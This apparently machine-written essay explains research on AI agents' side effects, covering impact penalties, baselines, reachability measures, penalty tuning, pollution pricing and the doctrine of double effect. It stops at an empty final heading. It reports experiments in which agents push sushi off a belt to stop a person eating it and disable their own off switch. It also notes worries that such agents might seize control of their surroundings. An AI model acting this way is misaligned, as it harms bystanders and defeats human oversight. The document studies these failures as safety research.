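# Intended and unintended effects of an AI agent's task, and when the agent should clean up after itself

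## The power plant example and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal someone has set for it. In AI safety research, the side effects problem is how to get such an agent to reach its goal without needlessly damaging other things. Suppose a utility company tells an agent to build a power plant. The agent clears a field, lays a temporary road, pours concrete and, some years later, starts the turbines. Houses get electricity, smoke drifts downwind, the river gets slightly warmer, and the frogs that lived in the field are gone. The company mentioned only the plant in its instruction, not any of these other changes.

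People sort such changes easily. Electricity reaching the houses is a task effect, part of the task's purpose. The temporary road is an instrumental effect, a change the agent made only as a step towards the plant. The smoke is a by-product, neither part of the goal nor a step towards it. A sensible builder leaves the electricity flowing, removes the road and fits a filter to the chimney. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who has written several of the main papers on the subject, made the same distinction on the podcast AXRP in 2021. She said that pollution is not an intended effect of building a nuclear plant, whereas longer lives are a desirable effect of curing cancer. The nuclear plant case comes from *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a list by the podcast's host, Daniel Filan. Krakovna also said she had no good answer to how an agent's incentives should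 reflect the difference.

### Why the designer cannot list everything

The modern discussion starts with an example from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list in advance everything that needs its own penalty. A reward that covers only the box gives no weight to the rest of the room, so an agent that maximises it will accept major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the box.

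In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) use "side effects" only for effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied the best possible behaviour for the given reward. This excludes damage caused by clumsiness. It also means that more training does not prevent side effects. If the best behaviour for a robot's reward involves breaking a vase, a better-trained robot will break it more reliably.

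In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered a related difficulty, known as the frame problem. In formal logic, a rule that painting an object changes its colour does not imply that its position stays the same. With M actions and N properties, almost M × N extra rules are needed to specify what does not change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have since more or less solved this with formal versions of a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

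The designer of an agent faces the same long list, except that it now contains things the agent *should* leave unchanged, and a default about what usually happens does not supply them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) sketches what a complete objective for a factory robot might contain. The robot should assemble widgets without spilling the paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring workers. The sketch ends in "etc.", and the difficulty is in specifying everything that the "etc." covers.

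Lindner and colleagues split the ideal reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and designers get it roughly right because the task is what they were thinking about. The second covers how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task, and it has to account for everything else that could happen. Nobody can write out the second part in full, so researchers looked for a simpler substitute and proposed a general penalty for changing the surroundings.

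Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that a general penalty for side effects might work. First, side effects are similar across jobs. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one may carry over to the other. Second, the world already reflects many human preferences, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than help. The second reason holds only on average. In the power plant example, the houses had no electricity before the plant, and the company wanted to change that.

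### States, actions and a penalty

The proposals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores for what it does. A *state*, s, is a complete description of the world at one moment, including which walls stand, how warm the river is, and where the crane points. An *action*, a, is a move the agent can make, such as lowering a girder, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, r(s, a), a number that should be high when the agent does what the designer asked. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than early ones.

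Programmers call the action of doing nothing a noop. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as having the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. In a simulated world, the noop is simply one of the available actions, but outside simulation it is harder to say what counts as doing nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that if a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops, it is far from passive. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The same problem arises for a building agent with a girder hanging from its crane.

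With these terms the proposal fits on one line. At each step the agent's score is

r(s, a) − β · d(s, s′)

The task reward r(s, a) is what the agent would receive without the penalty. In the second term, s is the state of the world that the agent has actually produced. (Strictly, the comparison comes one step later than the reward, once the action has taken effect.) The baseline, s′, is another state of the world, to which s is compared. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty weight, β, sets how much that number counts against the task reward. If the weight is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent may cause large unintended effects, as *Low impact agency* (2023) observes of a similar weight. The whole subtracted term is the impact penalty, and its attraction is that it doesn't need a list of the things,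 such as vases, that the agent should avoid breaking.

The rest depends on the choice of s′ and d. The literature mostly uses three baselines, and a plant that is half-built after the agent has worked for two years shows how they differ.

The *starting-state baseline* is the field on the day the agent arrived, with grass and frogs but no walls. The *initial inaction baseline* is the field as it would be today if the agent had done nothing for those two years. It has no plant, but the grass has grown, and it includes any barn the farmer next door has built in the meantime. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the half-built plant as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action, with the same walls but one girder fewer.

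So under either of the baselines without a plant, the agent receives a penalty for the whole half-built structure at every step while it stands. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for each girder only once, when it lowers that girder.

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explains that a baseline represents what happens by default and is used to filter out changes the agent did not cause. The default outcome may be terrible, so a baseline is not a model of good conduct. If a barn would have burned down without the agent, for example, the fire is not part of the agent's impact.

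*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), however, interprets each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit human purposes. The starting-state baseline fits a world that people have already arranged as they like it. Initial inaction fits a world that will come to suit people through processes already under way when the agent arrives. Stepwise inaction fits a world that people and other processes keep rearranging in response to what the agent does.

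### Measuring impact by lost options

The obvious deviation measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline, has a serious flaw. Any irreversible step makes the return impossible and so incurs the maximum penalty, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent building a power plant would incur that penalty once the concrete sets, and poisoning the river afterwards would not increase it.

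Krakovna and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing test with a count of lost options, which they call *relative reachability*. The measure takes every possible state of the world and compares how easily the agent can get there from the actual state with how easily it could have got there from the baseline:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0 )

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s, x) is the reachability of x from s, which in the simplest version is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. The "max" discards gains in reachability, so the result is the average loss.

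Suppose a robot can be on the left or right side of a room, and a vase can be whole or broken. This gives four states, all reachable from a baseline in which the robot has not moved. If the robot smashes the vase while crossing the room, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so d = 2/4. If it walks around the vase, it can still reach all four states, so d = 0.

If the detour reduces the robot's reward by 2 points and the penalty is applied once, any β above 4 makes the detour worthwhile. With a second vase there are eight states, and the robot loses four of them by breaking one vase and six by breaking both. The measure therefore separates small damage from large, but each additional broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before.

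Vases can be mended, so a refined version of the measure counts a state n steps away as γⁿ of an option, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a value the paper used, an intact vase that would take a hundred steps of gluing to restore counts as about 0.37 of an option, so the agent is still penalized for breaking it.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in a small puzzle where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it aside to a place where it can still be moved. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting position, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired. An agent with no penalty scored 0, as did agents with the can-I-get-back measure under all three baselines. Agents with relative reachability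 scored close to 1.

Turner and colleagues generalised the count of options into a measure called *attainable utility*. Instead of asking which states the agent can reach, it takes a set of extra reward functions, unrelated to the task, and asks how much the agent could earn on each of them if it tried:

d(s, s′) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|

Here 𝓡 is the set of extra reward functions, the sum runs over them, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could earn under a given function starting from s. Krakovna and colleagues state it in this form. The extra functions don't have to relate to what people value. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, thirty by default, and in one of their test worlds five were enough to prevent the side effect. Their explanation is that serious damage hampers nearly any goal. Expensive equipment can make many kinds of widget, so an agent that wrecks it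 becomes worse at many jobs, including the one the designer would have specified if they had been more careful.

The vertical bars mean that attainable utility penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. The off switch shows why penalizing gains can be useful. An agent that disables its own off switch gets better at most goals, since it can't pursue any of them once it is off, and a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize this. Krakovna and colleagues found that, under the initial inaction baseline, agents whose penalty counted only decreases disabled the switch, while agents whose penalty counted every change left it alone. They also acknowledge that penalizing gains can get in the way of desirable change. For example, electricity from a power plant opens up new options, and a penalty on every change in ability treats those options as impact.

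### Why the starting state makes a bad baseline

Amodei and colleagues identified the problem with the starting-state baseline in 2016. An agent that is penalized for every difference from the starting state will avoid changing things, but it will also resist change from any other source, including the natural course of events and other people's actions. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock's moving hands. This behaviour is called *interference*, and the standard demonstration of it involves sushi.

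In the version by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a small simulated restaurant moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's moves. A hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, a task unrelated to the sushi. It can take a path that leaves the sushi alone, or one on which it steps into the dish's square and pushes the dish off the belt. Both paths take the same number of moves, so the task reward doesn't favour either.

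The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop the person from eating the dish. The dish is uneaten in the starting state, and once the person eats it, no state that contains the dish can be reached. A penalty based on comparison with the starting state counts that loss against the agent. Pushing the dish off the belt keeps those states reachable and reduces the penalty, so the agent does this and the person loses their lunch.

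The scores support this. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, leaving the sushi alone most of the time because the sushi did not affect its reward. With relative reachability or attainable utility and the starting-state baseline, it did worse, scoring 0. Krakovna and colleagues had tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the best one, so a badly chosen weight probably doesn't explain the low score. With either inaction baseline, the scores were close to perfect, because the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world, where the agent does nothing.

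In the same experiment, however, the can-I-get-back measure did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can never return to the exact starting position and the penalty stays at its maximum. A constant penalty gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. Krakovna told AXRP that she regards this result as an artefact of the toy world.

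Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defined an interference incentive. An agent has one if, when the task reward is removed and only its incentive to avoid side effects remains, it can score better by doing something else than by following the default, such as standing still. An agent with no task should have no incentive to interfere, for example by taking away someone's food.

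They applied the definition to agents that earn extra reward for keeping possible later tasks feasible, which is a close relative of counting options. Put in terms of a sandwich, their simplest case has two states, whole and eaten. By default the sandwich passes from whole to eaten and never back, but the agent can prevent it. Let F(whole) and F(eaten) be the weights on later tasks that call for each state. The agent gains by interfering whenever

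F(whole) > (1 − γ) · F(eaten)

With γ at 0.99, the person gets to eat the sandwich only if later tasks that need it gone weigh at least a hundred times as much as later tasks that need it whole. Someone would have to choose such weights deliberately. In the sushi world, agents with this incentive but no baseline interfered once per episode, while agents whose incentive included an inaction baseline never interfered. When the values were estimated by a neural network rather than calculated exactly, the rates were 0.64 and 0.05 per episode, respectively.

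The starting-state baseline is harmless when only the agent changes its environment, but other people also change things around a building site. Over two years, the farmer next door brings in two harvests and fells some trees, and an agent that measures its effects against the starting state has an incentive to stop him. Krakovna goes further in a note to the AXRP interview, worrying that an agent with such an interference incentive might try to gain control of its surroundings to keep them stable and prevent people from using up options.

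### How far the tests went

Researchers studied these penalties mainly from 2016 to 2021 and tested them in tiny simulated worlds. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) introduced nine of these worlds, called gridworlds. In each, an agent moves square by square on a grid and earns a visible reward, while a hidden score records whether it also behaved safely. The box puzzle comes from that set. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is infeasible in much larger worlds. In 2021 Krakovna said SafeLife, a more elaborate game world, was the most complex setting in which anyone had tested an impact penalty. She said the results there were encouraging, but that even the basic test of a robot crossing a realistic room with vases in it had not yet been done.

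Failures in these small tests are more informative than successes. If a penalty makes an agent steal sushi on a board of a few squares, the fault lies in the incentive, and there is little reason to expect it to vanish in a larger world. Success on the board is much weaker evidence that the penalty would work on a building site. Research on such penalties continues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for instance, builds on attainable utility and adjusts the penalty weight while the agent runs. Meanwhile, unlisted damage now occurs in everyday use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts harm outside the project at hand in 42% of its reports of AI agents mishandling files.

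None of the formulas separates the power plant's effects as the sensible builder did. Compared with a baseline in which the agent never started work, the lit houses and the smoke are both changes, and the penalty doesn't distinguish the changes that somebody wanted from the rest. Only the task reward could favour the electricity over the smoke, but the company's instruction covered only the plant. Before an agent can have the right incentives on such a job, someone has to decide which of its effects belong to the goal and which it should undo.

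## Unnecessary, unwanted and unintended effects

To decide which effects an agent should avoid or undo, we need a definition of a side effect, and researchers have proposed several that conflict. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is "unnecessary for achieving its objective". A robot can cross a room without breaking the vase in its path, so breaking the vase is a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with making an omelette. Breaking eggs is also irreversible, but the task requires it, so the agent should break them.

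Lindner and colleagues instead say that a side effect occurs when the agent's behaviour diverges from what the designer intended because of something the designer did not anticipate. They mention agents that get a high score in a video game by exploiting the game rather than by doing what the designer wanted. Amodei and colleagues treat that behaviour as a different problem, reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy way to maximise its reward that defeats the purpose of the task.

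*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. They arise because the agent's actions affect aspects of its surroundings that its model of the world and its objective leave out. In one example, designers carefully test a self-driving car for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. The car still drives through a puddle without slowing down and soaks the people on the pavement, because its model doesn't include splashing.

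The broadest definition of a side effect comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) define a side effect as any change, good or bad, that a plan causes and the goal doesn't explicitly prescribe. They concede that this may not match everyday usage. The definition is practical because a program can apply it without knowing what anyone wants, by comparing the changes it predicts with the text of the goal.

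### Where the definitions disagree

All four definitions cover the broken vase. They disagree about most of the cases that matter for a power plant.

| Change | Unnecessary for the objective | Contrary to the designer's intent | Undesired and left out of the objective | Not prescribed in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase broken on a short cut | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eggs broken for an omelette | No | No | No | Yes |
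| Smoke, when a filter exists | Yes | Yes, if the designer overlooked it | Yes | Yes |
| Smoke, when no filter exists | No | Yes, if the designer overlooked it | Yes | Yes |
| Falcons nesting on the chimney, to everyone's delight | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If no filter exists, the plant cannot run without making smoke, so Krakovna's test groups the smoke with the broken eggs. But the people downwind mind the smoke, while the cook doesn't mind the broken eggs. The test determines whether the agent could have avoided a change, but not whether the change hurts anyone. An effect can also be unnecessary without being unwanted, since the plant could run without the falcons and nobody wants them gone. Amodei and colleagues point out that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

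Defining side effects by intent has a different weakness. If the company's engineers expected the smoke and approved the plant anyway, the agent has done what they intended. By Lindner and colleagues' definition, the smoke is then no longer a side effect, even though the neighbours breathe just as much of it.

Definitions based on intent and definitions based on undesired effects also give different results when an agent lacks relevant knowledge. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars' objective, not running into obstacles, was what people wanted, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds. Saisubramanian and colleagues count the stoppage as a negative side effect. Under Lindner and colleagues' oracle test it presumably would not be one, since the best behaviour for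 the cars' reward would include edging forward.

Under the broadest definition, that of Klassen and colleagues, electricity reaching the houses is a side effect, because the company's instruction mentioned only the power plant. Krakovna's test can give the same odd answer if one reads the objective literally, because a plant can be built without any power lines. To get the sensible answer, someone has to supply the purpose that the instruction left out.

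Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, complains that AI researchers have left the term vague. As a result, a method that avoids "side effects" in one paper may not avoid what another paper means by them. Ashton also objects that calling a harm a side effect tacitly lowers someone's responsibility for it. The remedy Ashton proposes is a procedure:

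1. List the outcomes that the agent's policy aims at.
2. Add every intermediate outcome that is necessary for them.
3. Treat whatever else causally depends on the policy as a side effect.

Ashton calls the rule behind the second step the omelette requirement: anyone who intends to make an omelette also intends to break the eggs. The rule matters for machine learning because designers usually specify an objective and leave the program to work out how to achieve it.

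The rest of the procedure can't start until someone has completed step one. According to the paper's abstract, an algorithm's side effects exist only once someone knows its purpose and has mapped the relevant causal mechanisms. For example, warm water from a power plant is waste if the plant exists only to make electricity, but a task effect if the town also uses it to heat homes.

### Sorting the plant's consequences

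Once the purpose is specified, the plant's consequences fall into four groups. These groups call for different treatment, so using a single word for everything outside the goal causes problems.

*Task effects* are the electricity in the houses and whatever people do with it, such as a clinic keeping its vaccines cold. The agent should leave these alone.

*Instrumental effects* include the temporary road, the cleared field and the poured concrete. They are necessary when the agent makes them but may stop being necessary later. Krakovna's example on AXRP was an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the agent is outside, the door no longer needs to be open, and the agent should close it. Similarly, the temporary road serves no purpose after the last lorry has left. The concrete, however, has to stay as long as the plant runs, and some effects, such as breaking an egg, cannot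 be undone. A test of necessity therefore has to specify a time, because an effect that was necessary last year may not be necessary today.

*Avoidable by-products* include smoke that a filter would catch. The agent should prevent them, or clean them up if they have already occurred.

*Unavoidable by-products* include waste heat. Any plant that makes electricity from steam has to shed some of its heat, and the agent can only choose whether it goes into the river or the air. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the similar example of a car whose every route to its destination has puddles. They suggest that users who learn that an effect is unavoidable may accept the system as it is. They also describe an approach by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent stops operating if it finds that it cannot avoid a side effect. Such an agent would never build a steam power plant. Saisubramanian and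 colleagues consider the approach unsuitable where people want the agent to finish the job and minimize the damage.

They say that how far to reduce the damage depends on the user's tolerance, and that the trade-off is harder to settle when the task and the damage are measured in different units. This wording hides a further difficulty, which is that the damage can fall on people other than the user, such as the person the car soaks or those who live downwind of the smoke a company accepts.

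The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable effects is also blurry. If a filter costs a tenth of the plant's earnings, the smoke is avoidable. If the only filter on the market costs more than the plant will ever earn, the smoke is still technically avoidable, but the plant can't afford to prevent it. Most by-products fall between these cases, so the agent has to weigh how difficult or expensive a by-product is to prevent against the harm it does.

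### Using the penalty weight to draw the line

Krakovna and colleagues proposed using the penalty weight β for this weighing. They rejected a flat ban on irreversible change because it would forbid making an omelette, however much the designer wanted one. With a penalty, the agent compares what it gains with what it disturbs. Walking into the vase saves only a little time, so the penalty outweighs the gain. Breaking the eggs earns the whole reward for the omelette, which is larger than the penalty. The task reward thus shows which changes the task needs, and nobody has to label them.

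The proposal works for the vase and the eggs. An invented power plant shows what it depends on. Let running the plant earn a task reward of 10. Electricity changes the world by 6 units, on whatever deviation measure the designer has chosen, and pollution changes it by 3. A filter costs 1 and removes all the pollution. If the agent makes one decision, covering the plant's whole life, it has three options:

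| Option | Task reward | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant without filter | 10 | 9 | 10 − 9β |
| Plant with filter | 9 | 6 | 9 − 6β |

The agent prefers filtering the smoke to releasing it when 9 − 6β > 10 − 9β, or β > 1/3. It prefers the filtered plant to no plant when 9 − 6β > 0, or β < 1.5. Any weight between 1/3 and 1.5 therefore produces a clean, running plant. This range is wide enough that a designer could guess a suitable value, such as β = 1, without knowing why it works.

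Now suppose the plant serves a region that had no electricity before, so that electricity changes the world by 30 units instead of 6, with everything else the same. The scores become 10 − 33β without the filter and 9 − 30β with it. The agent still prefers the filter only if β is above 1/3. But the filtered plant is now worth running only if β is below 0.3, and the unfiltered one only if β is below about 0.303. The agent therefore leaves the filter off whenever β is low enough for it to build the plant, and no value of β makes it run a plant with the filter.

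The smoke is no worse in the second case and the filter is no dearer. The penalty fails because the intended effect is large. One number has to settle two questions, whether to clean up and whether to do the job at all, and a big task effect pulls the answers apart. If R is the reward for running the plant, c the cost of the filter, E the impact of the electricity and P that of the pollution, the agent builds the clean plant only when

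c/P < β < (R − c)/E

With the numbers above, this range disappears once E reaches 27. If the filter's cost drops to 0.5, weights between about 0.17 and 0.32 work even with E at 30. The vase is an easy case for the same reason, since walking around it takes almost no extra effort.

Raising the reward from 10 to 12 reopens a narrow range, from 0.33 to 0.37. But to know that 12 was needed, the designer would have had to know how heavily the penalty would count the electricity, and raise the reward to offset it. A larger reward can also outweigh the penalty for more damage. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) recommends a ceiling on the task reward so that an agent cannot accept a large penalty in exchange for an even larger gain.

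The problem is most serious for deviation measures that count gains as well as losses, such as attainable utility. It might be smaller under a measure that counts only lost options, because such a measure might assign the electricity very little impact.

The failure has a geometric cause that applies well beyond power plants. Suppose each option is plotted on a graph, with impact on the horizontal axis and task reward on the vertical axis. An agent that maximises reward minus β times impact can only choose options that a straight ruler laid across the top of the points would touch. In the second case, a line from "no plant" to "plant without filter" passes through a reward of 9.09 at an impact of 30. The filtered plant has a reward of 9 at that impact, just below the line, so no value of β makes the agent choose it. It is still a sensible option, because nothing else on the list offers as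 much reward for as little impact.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) measures how much an agent can miss in this way. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent has several goals and often combines them into a weighted sum. Shah and Jeewa used a simple game in which a submarine collects treasure. The more valuable treasure is farther away, so value competes with speed. The game has ten best trade-offs, which lie on an inward curve, as the filtered plant does. Agents trained with 11 different weightings together found only two of the ten, the nearest treasure and the farthest. These are the extremes, like no plant and a dirty plant in the power plant example. A method that tracks many trade-offs at once, without weights, found nine.

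### Searching for a safe weight

Even if a good weight β exists, the designer still has to find it. The obvious way is to start with a β so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer could lower β a million times while the agent still does nothing, then skip the whole safe range in the next step.

This can also happen with the invented plant. Suppose electricity counts for 26 units, just under the point where the safe range vanishes. The agent then builds the clean plant only if β lies between 0.333 and 0.346. A designer who lowers β by 0.05 at a time sees no plant at 0.35 and a smoking one at 0.30. Lindner and colleagues note that any fixed step size carries this risk, and that other common tuning procedures do no better. The designer can at least see smoke, but *Low impact agency* adds that people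 may not notice when they have left the safe range, because an agent might know of long-term effects that its designers cannot foresee.

Armstrong and Levinstein also doubt that a safe range exists in many cases. Once an advanced AI visibly does anything, people will report and comment on it, and the news may affect economic policy or the later development of AI. If the penalty counts all of that, the agent can only do nothing or have a large impact. This worry is about very capable agents that predict such consequences in detail, and it applies less to a program that only forecasts river temperatures.

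Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility with colleagues, gave a more hopeful analysis on his site, turntrout, of when a designer can lower the weight β without being surprised. Suppose every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the reasonable plans differ in usefulness by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, once β is low enough for the agent to choose a reasonable plan, the designer can cut it to a third of that value before the agent chooses a catastrophic one. The designer still has to start cautiously, and Turner suggests an initial allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip, with increases of the same size.

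His condition is plausible for an agent that might take over the world to make paperclips, since taking over the world has far more impact than making a few paperclips. It does not help with the plant, where the bad plan has an impact of 33 and the good plan 30, a ratio of 1.1. An impact penalty is therefore better suited to preventing disasters that dwarf the task than to removing a modest by-product of a large task.

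Turner also compares the penalty with a hard limit, under which the agent may do whatever earns the most reward if its total impact stays within a fixed allowance. Amodei and colleagues had earlier mentioned such a "budget" of impact. Turner proves that a limit can select every plan that some penalty weight would select, and some plans that no weight would. For the plant with 30 units of electricity, a limit anywhere from 30 to just under 33 permits the electricity but rules out the smoke, so the agent buys the filter. A lower limit rules out the plant, and a higher one lets the agent skip the filter. The designer therefore needs to know the size of the intended effect to within ten per cent, and the agent may use any leftover allowance to do damage.

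Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another approach, from their earlier work. The agent puts the task first, but the designer allows it to give up to a stated amount of task reward, called slack, to reduce side effects. With a slack of 1, the agent considers only options that earn at least 9 and picks the least harmful of them. It therefore picks the filtered plant, however large the electricity's impact, because "no plant" earns too little to be considered. They acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm because the task comes first. If no filter existed, the agent would run the plant however poisonous the smoke was. The agent uses human feedback, rather than a general measure of change, to learn which effects to reduce.

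### Pricing the damage

Economists studied the problem of the smoking chimney long before AI researchers did, and they call the smoke an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produces it. The company and its customers agree on a price for electricity, but the soot falls on a farmer downwind who had no part in the agreement. Amodei and colleagues suggest that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for what people actually care about, which is avoiding negative externalities.

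Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, set out the standard treatment of pollution in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. The government taxes each unit of pollution by an amount equal to the damage that one more unit does. The polluter then has a reason to clean up until removing the next unit costs more than the tax on it.

Suppose the plant's filter comes in stages. Removing the first unit of pollution costs 0.1, the second 0.3 and the third 0.6, which adds up to the same 1 as before. If each unit does 0.5 of damage and is taxed at that amount, the agent removes two units and pays the tax on the third. It spends 0.4 on cleaning and 0.5 on tax, which leaves it with 9.1 of the original 10. Removing all three would leave it with 9. On this reasoning, the third unit should remain, because removing it would cost 0.6 and prevent only 0.5 of damage.

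In these terms, an impact penalty is a tax with a single rate, β, on every change the agent makes. Its main fault is that it taxes the electricity along with the smoke. Pigou's tax doesn't apply to the electricity, so the amount of electricity makes no difference, and the plant with 30 units runs just as cleanly as the plant with 6. If electricity also benefits people who don't pay for it, Pigou's approach would call for a subsidy.

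Pricing also works for unavoidable by-products, and nobody has to decide whether they were necessary. If no filter is available, the plant should run only if its earnings of 10 exceed the damage from three units of smoke, that is, if smoke is priced below about 3.3 per unit.

Pigou's method requires someone to know the price of the harm. Pricing smoke requires knowing how far it drifts, what it does to lungs and crops, and how much money a damaged lung is worth. The frogs in the field have no market price. Someone must also have decided to tax smoke in the first place, which brings back the list of harms that an impact penalty was meant to avoid. The method weighs a known harm against the cost of preventing it, but the agent's designers wanted protection against harms they had not thought of.

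A tax set at the right level can still leave someone with a grievance. Efficiency doesn't require that the farmer receive the tax money, so he may go on breathing the third unit of smoke without compensation. The tax also doesn't depend on why the smoke was produced. A company that burned tyres to drive the farmer off his land would owe the same amount per unit as one whose furnace produced smoke as a by-product, although most people would judge the two companies very differently.

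## Intended and merely foreseen harm

The company that burns tyres to drive a farmer off his land needs the smoke to reach him, but the power company doesn't. If someone offered each of them a free filter, the power company would accept it and the tyre burner would refuse, because the filter would keep the smoke from driving the farmer away. Moral philosophers built the doctrine of double effect on this difference. The doctrine concerns when a person may cause serious harm while doing something good.

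### The conditions for causing harm

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas asked whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had thought not. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, in this case saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and that the defender need intend only the first. He added that a defender who uses more violence than necessary acts unlawfully (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*).

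In 1949 Joseph Mangan stated the conditions in a form that philosophers still cite. A person may do something that he expects to have both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the action is good or at least indifferent in itself;
2. he intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. he has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

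The operator of a coal plant without a filter knows that the smoke will make people downwind ill. Making electricity is good, and he wants the electricity, not the illness. The illness also doesn't help produce the electricity, because the plant would generate just as much if the wind carried all the smoke out to sea. So he meets the first three conditions, and whether he meets the fourth depends on the facts. Keeping a hospital running might justify some illness, but lighting a billboard would not.

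A version of these conditions in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that anyone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Without this requirement, the conditions might seem to let the operator of a useful plant do without a filter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests making the requirement a separate condition, and cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. In the invented example above, a filter costs 1 out of earnings of 10, and an operator who declines to buy it fails the condition even if he regrets the smoke.

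Whether an operator has minimised harm depends on the options available at the time. If he started up before filters existed, he loses that excuse when a filter comes on the market. The same applies to ash in the river that he couldn't remove last year but can remove now.

People can still have a duty to prevent harm they don't intend. The encyclopedia lists the opposite belief among the common misreadings of the doctrine. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only at relief. In war, customary humanitarian law requires armies to take all feasible precautions against incidental civilian deaths, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to move civilians under their control away from targets as far as feasible. Mangan's conditions don't cover repair after the event, because they concern whether to act at all. Any duty to compensate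 the farmer must come from elsewhere, such as his rights or the law of damages, but the doctrine doesn't cancel it.

### The two bombers

The standard example is a pair of wartime pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that civilians living nearby will die. Even if both kill the same number of people and are equally certain that they will, many people judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the strategic bomber may act permissibly.

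The doctrine treats the two bombers differently because the deaths are a means for the terror bomber and a by-product for the strategic bomber. If every civilian survived, the terror bomber's plan would fail, while the strategic bomber's would still succeed and he could be glad that they lived.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett showed that this test needs careful wording. The strategic bomber may well say that he would not have flown if he had believed that nobody would die. He knows that bombs big enough to destroy the factory will kill the neighbours, so he would assume that a raid without deaths had missed. To separate the two pilots, the question has to change the pilot's beliefs about the deaths and whatever they would cause, but keep the belief that the factory will be destroyed. Bennett accepted that the pilots differ in this way, but he could not see why the difference should matter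 morally, since each of them uses all his skill to stay on a course that he knows will kill people.

Di Nucci questions the example itself in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, arguing that it leaves too much open about the two pilots' circumstances and psychology. If the pilots differ in other respects, those differences may explain why people judge them differently.

### The problem of closeness

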